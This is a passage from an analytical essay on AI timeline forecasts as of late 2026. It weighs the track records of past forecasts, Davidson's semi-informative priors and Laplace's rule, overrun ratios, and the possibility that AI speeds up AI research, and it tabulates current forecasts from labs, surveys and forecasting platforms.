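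The timing of Todd's scoring also biases the count toward forecasts that were too low. Several of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, and he scored them in October. He could already count a forecast as too low if AI had passed the predicted level, but he couldn't yet count one as too high, because it might still come true. His own revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out to be too high. The questions also aren't independent. A single advance in training AI to reason could raise scores in both mathematics and programming, so two forecasts may have been wrong for the same reason.

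These objections weaken the claim that people underestimate AI in general, but they don't explain errors as large as the one on FrontierMath, where AI neared Todd's forecast for 2030 more than three years early.

Critics also doubt that benchmark scores show much about ability. Reasoning models improved most where a computer can quickly check the answer, as it can when testing whether code runs but not when judging a company's strategy. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how enthusiasts became less hopeful during 2025, when those gains didn't carry over to messier work.

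Marcus's *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* reproduces a long list of language models' weaknesses that he drew up in summer 2025. The models broke the rules of chess, invented facts, and struggled with unfamiliar situations. He thought it unbelievable that developers would solve all of these problems within two or three years. That period has not ended, so his forecast is still open. But he also wrote that he saw no evidence of AI outcompeting human scientists and technologists except in menial work, such as autocomplete for coding. If even some of the mathematical results of 2026 are sound, that judgment became outdated in little more than a year.

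Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that the two groups were about equally accurate on AI's progress in 2025. Good forecasts of benchmarks therefore don't settle who is right about human-level AI. The two groups may agree about next year's scores and still disagree about whether higher scores will lead to machines that can do whole jobs.

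### Has human-level AI already arrived?

As of late 2026, no system is widely accepted as human-level AI. When GPT-6 Astra was released in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might begin the era of AGI, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* report. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion. In the Cybernews poll, over a fifth of researchers said AGI already existed, but 52.4% said reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough, as Playtech reports. Both of Metaculus's questions about general AI were still open in late October.

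Part of this dispute is about definitions. Someone impressed by AI's mathematics and programming could reasonably say that AI meets the poll's loose definition. That wouldn't show that the forecast from researchers surveyed in 2016 was too late, because their date of 2061 was for machines that can do every task.

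## What do base rates say about current forecasts?

In late 2026, published forecasts of when AI would match people at intellectual work ranged from 2027 to the end of the century. Someone who knew only that researchers had tried to build such AI for 70 years without success might reasonably put the chance of success in the next ten years at 3% to 12%. Most current forecasters give a higher figure because they also consider what AI can already do. How far a forecast should depart from the base rate depends on how much weight that evidence deserves.

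### The forecasts standing in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, gives some of the earliest dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. A system could meet this definition and still be a poor lawyer, so this milestone isn't quite human-level AI.

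The group's dates moved by years within a single year. In January it expected AI to be able to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. By April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave median dates of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for an "automated coder," which an AI company would value more than all of its human software engineers. Seven months later, all of the group's forecasters expected the more demanding milestone in 2027. Dates that change this much depend heavily on the latest data, although forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence.

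Companies have also named dates. OpenAI has an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might fail. A goal like this isn't necessarily a forecast, since a company may choose a date it expects to miss in order to motivate its staff. Anthropic expected "powerful AI," able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned this into a more precise forecast and gave it about a 6% chance.

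| Forecaster | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | A superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, easier question | A system that passes four set tests | September 2027 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a goal) |
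| Metaculus, harder question | A system that passes a two-hour conversation test, among others | November 2030 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines that can do every occupation | 2098 |

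Some of these dates are also conditional. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project decided to forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as technically feasible. If governments or companies slow development and the AI researcher arrives in 2030, nobody will know for certain whether the 2027 forecast was wrong.

Surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues argue that this agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence for those dates. The agreement strengthens it only a little, because the methods are less independent than they look. The people who use them read the same news, study many of the same benchmarks and often read each other's work.

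### How well have people forecast other technologies?

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright checked the list in 2002 and found that fewer than half had arrived in time, although about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) scored forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. These forecasts were quite accurate overall, but they too were much better on gathering and processing information than on technologies with physical effects.

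Forecasts about cultured meat, which producers grow from animal cells, did far worse. The research group Rethink Priorities collected 273 of them, mostly from companies that hoped to sell the meat. By 2021, the deadlines for 84 had passed, and only nine of those had come true.

Human-level AI belongs in both groups. It is a computing technology, and computing forecasts have done well, probably because chips improved steadily for decades. But many of its forecasters work for companies that hope to sell it. An enthusiast can therefore cite a success rate of 80% and a sceptic can cite 11% without either making an obvious mistake.

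Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in records like these and concluded that we can learn very little from them. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 is easy to check (the figure was about 370). But for a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, it's unclear whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and could do nothing else would count.

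Most forecasters also didn't say how confident they were. If half of someone's predictions come true, they were well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but overconfident if they gave each one 90%. How hard the questions were also matters, because anyone can get a good record by predicting that the world's population will grow. Researchers rarely know how a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, would have scored on the same questions. Forecasters may not have tried hard either, since most studies had no plan to check the answers.

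The psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of expert judgment avoid most of these problems. His experts made forecasts up to 25 years ahead, but when he published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. Most of the forecasts he called long-term covered three to five years. Muehlhauser found that accuracy fell over that time by less than he had assumed, which is mildly encouraging but is little guide to the accuracy of a forecast for 2050.

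The choice of past cases may also reflect a person's view of history. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disagreements about whether AI will transform society are mainly about how technology develops over time. One of their examples is the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling and turned this into a general law of acceleration. He later predicted that technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini are probably right about disagreements over the very long run. But disagreements about 2027 are often about what current AI systems can do, and more data could settle those.

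### A base rate from 70 years of trying

We can avoid scoring old forecasts by asking how long ambitious research projects usually take. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI. Davidson asked what chance this person should give to AGI in the coming years. Such an estimate is called a prior because it comes before any evidence about how AI works or how good it has become. Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

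The simplest method treats each year as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used this approach to ask how sure we can be that the sun will rise tomorrow. His rule starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, then adds the real results. After 70 years without success, there has been one success in 72 attempts, so the chance for next year is 1/72. The chance for the next ten years is

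1 − (71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81) = 1 − 71/81 = 10/81,

or about 12%.

But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten years, a bolder forecast than Simon's. These figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year chance from 91% to 99%.

Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a much lower chance for the first year. If that chance is 1/N, and n years have passed without success, his usual assumptions give a chance for the next m years of

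m / (N + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson's central choice for N was 300, which gives a probability of 10/379, or about 2.6%, for the next ten years.

He arrived at 300 by comparing AGI with four kinds of past or hoped-for achievement.

| Comparison | Suggested chance in the first year |
|---|---|
| Ambitious goals that a scientific field was trying to reach | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) |
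| Major technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

Davidson considered the ambitious scientific goals the most relevant. He listed 11 that researchers had reached, which took a median of 75 years. By that standard, AI isn't late yet. Because the list leaves out goals that nobody reached, he also gave a cautious figure. The mathematical conjectures have the best data but are the least similar to AGI.

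Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. A first-year chance of 1/100 would give a 5.6% chance over the next ten years, and 1/1,000 would give 0.9%.

The low figures come mostly from these starting assumptions, and much less from the 70 years of failure. Someone who began at 1/300 should now be at 1/370, a small change, because they gave AGI only a 19% chance of arriving in those 70 years. Under Laplace's rule, by contrast, the failures alone lower the estimate from 1/2 to 1/72. Anyone confident that human-level AI is far away must therefore have a reason besides the failures, such as a belief that it was always going to take centuries.

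The starting date can matter as well. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, the method gives AGI almost no chance in the near future. But technology advanced very slowly for most of that time. When Davidson weighted each year by how much technology or the economy had grown, the seven millennia before 1956 counted as only about 140 to 220 modern years. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the earlier start then lowered the estimated chance of AGI by at most about a third.

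In a discussion of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's method, one commenter objected that the idea of a "first trial" at building AGI makes no sense. The objection is fair if we take the trials literally, since researchers don't make a separate attempt at AGI each year. But the formula can also be read as a probability distribution over how long AGI takes to build. Davidson checked it against models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. The chance of AGI in those models was much lower in the early decades, but later came within a factor of two of the chance in the simple model, because Davidson made no assumption about how many steps were left.

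### Why counting effort raises the answer

AI research in 1960 involved few people and very slow computers, so it seems odd to give that year the same weight as 2026. Davidson tried counting research instead of years, treating each 1% increase in the total research ever done on AI as one attempt.

American research as a whole grew by about 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, while the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year. At 11%, each 1% increase comes round about two and a half times as often, so one year of AI research counts as about 2.5 ordinary years. The last 70 years then count as 174, and the next ten as 25. The chance for the next ten years becomes

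25 / (300 + 174 + 25 − 1) ≈ 5%.

This method adds past failures as well as future attempts. But with a starting probability of 1/300, each failure lowers the estimate only slightly, so the added future attempts have the larger effect. Under Laplace's rule, the two effects almost cancel, and the result stays near 12%.

Computing power has grown faster still. To compare it with research, Davidson used the same image-recognition result as Cotra. Better algorithms had halved the computation needed about 5.5 times in seven years, while total AI research had roughly doubled, so one doubling of research was equivalent to five or six doublings of computation.

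If we take five, each doubling of computation counts as about 3.3 ordinary years. The largest amount of computation used to train an AI system has doubled about 70 times since 1956, based on Davidson's figures up to 2020 and growth of 3.6 times a year since then. Ten more years at that pace would add about 18 doublings, and the chance of AGI in that time would be about 10%.

That is probably too high for this method, because the growth in computation would be hard to sustain. For it to continue, computation would have to increase about 370,000-fold in ten years. Davidson expected computing to become about 100 times cheaper over 16 years. At that rate, companies would also have to spend about 20,000 times as much on their largest training runs.

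In 2021 Davidson combined several versions of the model and gave some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance by 2100 at 80%, so they clearly considered much more than the number of years researchers had been trying.

### How much evidence do current dates need?

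Davidson deliberately left out of his method how close AI is to human level. In 2021 he thought this made his short-term figures too high, because the best AI systems were far from AGI. By late 2026, AI had solved hard problems in mathematics and was writing most of the code at some companies, so the omission may well make those figures too low.

We can add this evidence using Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds from the base rate by the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times more likely the evidence would be if human-level AI were coming by a given date than if it weren't. The table shows how strong the evidence has to be to justify even odds.

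| Date | From a first-year chance of 1/300 | From Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) | 369 times likelier | 71 times likelier |
| Late 2030 (Metaculus, harder question) | 92 | 18 |
| 2042 (AI Impacts survey, every task) | 23 | 4.4 |

These figures are rough, because an AI that does research or passes a set of tests may be easier to build than AGI as Davidson defines it. Answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply about a 40% chance by 2050, which requires weaker evidence. With a starting chance of 1/300, the evidence has to be only about ten times likelier if AGI arrives by 2050 than if it doesn't.

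Ordinary evidence often justifies a factor as large as 369. For example, about one American in 1,000 gives birth in a given month, but nobody would apply that figure to a woman who is nine months pregnant. People disagree, though, about how far along AI is. An enthusiast might say that machines would be very unlikely to be solving open problems in mathematics if human-level AI were still 40 years away. A sceptic might reply that such problems suit computers because a program can check the answers, and that machines could master them long before they could run a company.

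The sceptic can also point out that Simon's evidence in 1957 seemed strong to him. A program that proves theorems sounds like something that comes shortly before human-level AI, but it came at least 69 years before. That is a good reason to use a smaller factor than today's evidence first suggests, but not to ignore the evidence, since the programs of 1957 could do almost nothing outside their narrow task and those of 2026 can do a great deal.

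### Correcting a date by past AI forecasts

A simpler approach is to take a current forecast and extend the time until its predicted date by as much as earlier AI forecasts overran. The size of the correction depends on which earlier forecasts we choose.

| Forecast | Lead time | Time it took | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer chess champion | 10 years | 40 years | 4 |
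| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code (at one software company) | 6 months | 13 months | About 2 |
| Brin, 2012: driverless cars for ordinary people (in one city) | 5 years | 8 years | 1.6 |
| Turing, 1950: five-minute conversation test | 50 years | At most 75 years | At most 1.5 |
| Hut, 1997: a computer beats the best Go players | 100 years or more | 19 years | 0.2 or less |

Todd's rule for recent claims by AI company leaders is that they take one to three times as long to come true as forecast. Metaculus's date of November 2030 is four years away, so the rule gives a range from 2030 to 2038. Using the chess ratio instead gives 2042, and using the Go ratio gives 2027.

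Applying a past overrun ratio to a very short lead time doesn't move the forecast date much. If Lifland and colleagues mean the end of 2027, their forecast was about 14 months ahead, so even the chess ratio moves it only to the middle of 2031. But some short forecasts have overrun by a much larger ratio, such as Musk's 2019 forecast of a million robotaxis within a year. The table leaves out forecasts like this because the event hasn't happened yet and the ratio is still growing. The table therefore understates the usual overrun.

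The method behind a forecast may matter more than who made it. Another forecast of a computer chess champion was almost exactly right. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, the first edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, published in 1995, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line, which reached Kasparov's level in 1997. That forecast covered only two years and used a rating scale that applies to both people and machines, which doesn't exist for human-level AI.

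The AI Futures Project tried to find the nearest thing to one. It estimated how many times faster AI makes programmers at AI companies, and called this number the coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means no gain, so its forecasters assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, put the uplift in August 2026 at 2, its doubling time at five months, and the level at which AI could replace human programmers at 20. The wait is then

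5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028.

The current uplift is the weakest number here. Much of the evidence for it comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive, and programmers have misjudged their own speedup before. Using Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 would delay the date by only two years, to the spring of 2030, because an exponential trend soon makes up for a low start. The larger risk to the forecast is that the trend does not continue at the same rate.

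The group got similar dates from METR's time horizons and from the growth of AI companies' revenue, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. But the same few people chose the numbers for all three calculations, and they admitted they might have favoured numbers that fit what they already believed.

### "Earlier dates failed, so these will too"

Every earlier date forecast for human-level AI has failed, which shows only that it hasn't arrived yet. Many people dismiss current dates because of these failures, but they aren't evidence that human-level AI is far away. Whether it arrives in 2030 or 2130, every forecast of a date before late 2026 would already have failed. Since the failures are equally likely in either case, they give us no reason to favor 2130 over 2030.

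Past failures show that a forecast of an early date is weak evidence by itself. Suppose prominent researchers announce that human-level AI is near in 95% of the decades when it is near, and in 80% of the decades when it isn't. Such an announcement should raise a 2.6% chance that it is near to only 3.1%. We should give the announcement little weight, but our estimate should still end up slightly above the base rate. Frequent false alarms make these announcements less informative without making human-level AI less likely.

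The argument from past failure would have gone badly wrong for chess. At the end of 1996, no computer had become champion in the 39 years since Simon's prediction, so Laplace's rule gave a chance of 1/41, or about 2.4%, for 1997. Yet anyone who checked the programs' ratings could see that they had almost caught up with Kasparov. This example benefits from hindsight, and other trends have stalled just short of their goal, but it shows why how close the machines are matters more than how many earlier forecasts failed.

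Past failures are stronger evidence against a forecast when the same person or method has failed repeatedly, so it is sensible to discount Musk's next date for driverless cars. It is less clear that Simon's errors should count against a forecaster who extends a measured trend, unless that forecaster also treats success on narrow tasks as a sign that success on other tasks will follow.

The forecasts about Go and mathematics that proved far too late are a reason to distrust confident claims that AI can't do something. They don't show that human-level AI will arrive in 2027, though enthusiasts sometimes reason as if they did.

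### What if AI speeds up AI research?

Using a base rate means assuming that the future will be reasonably similar to the past. That assumption could fail if AI does part of the research itself, so that a single year brings several years' worth of progress.

Some evidence suggests that this has started. METR estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. The estimate was the main reason they moved their dates earlier.

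A steady 1.7-fold speedup in research would not change the base rate much. Ten calendar years would count as 17 years of research, and with a first-year chance of 1/300, the chance of success would rise from 2.6% to 4.4%. A speedup that compounds, with faster research producing better AI that speeds up research again, would matter far more. If the pace were double the old rate in the first year and doubled again every year, the next ten years would contain over 2,000 years' worth of research at the old rate, and the chance would rise to about 85%.

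Research could run into other limits long before that. An AI system can propose an experiment in seconds, but running it may still take weeks on thousands of chips. If a fifth of the work can't be sped up, research as a whole can never go more than five times as fast, by the formula Brooks's argument implies. Ten years at five times the old pace would give a chance of about 12%. So forecasters who name 2027 must expect a speedup and also think either that human-level AI is already close or that few such limits will hold research back.

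Evidence from other companies is less dramatic. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and found that the tasks AI could handle in real research were much shorter than benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

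METR's estimate is for Anthropic, and Naam used little or no data from that company, so both could be right. A company can also speed up its research considerably with AI that is only good at short tasks. But if AI still needs a person to join those tasks, that need limits the feedback that would make the base rate a poor guide. Four months of data from one company isn't enough to tell whether AI will keep needing that help.

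People who accept METR's estimate still disagree about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the shift to earlier dates but worried that some people were overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Base rates for deployment

These calculations concern what AI can do. Forecasts about its use need a separate base rate, because a technology usually takes years to be adopted after it first works.

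Suppose there is a 40% chance that human-level AI will exist by 2036 and, if it does, a 25% chance that it will be doing half of all office work by then. The overall chance of human-level AI doing that much office work is then only 10%. A sceptic could safely bet against that outcome while believing human-level AI is quite likely.

The corrections for past errors should differ in the same way. The driverless-car record is a better guide than Todd's rule for work that depends on licences, new equipment or public trust, but it probably overstates the delay for software that a company can install in an afternoon.

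Some current definitions make forecasts about AI's capability hard to tell apart from forecasts about jobs. The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by what a company would rather do with its staff, but the company only has to prefer AI to its researchers, not fire them. It might keep them all for legal reasons, or because they can still help a little. If every AI researcher still has a job at the end of 2027, that alone won't show that the forecast was wrong.
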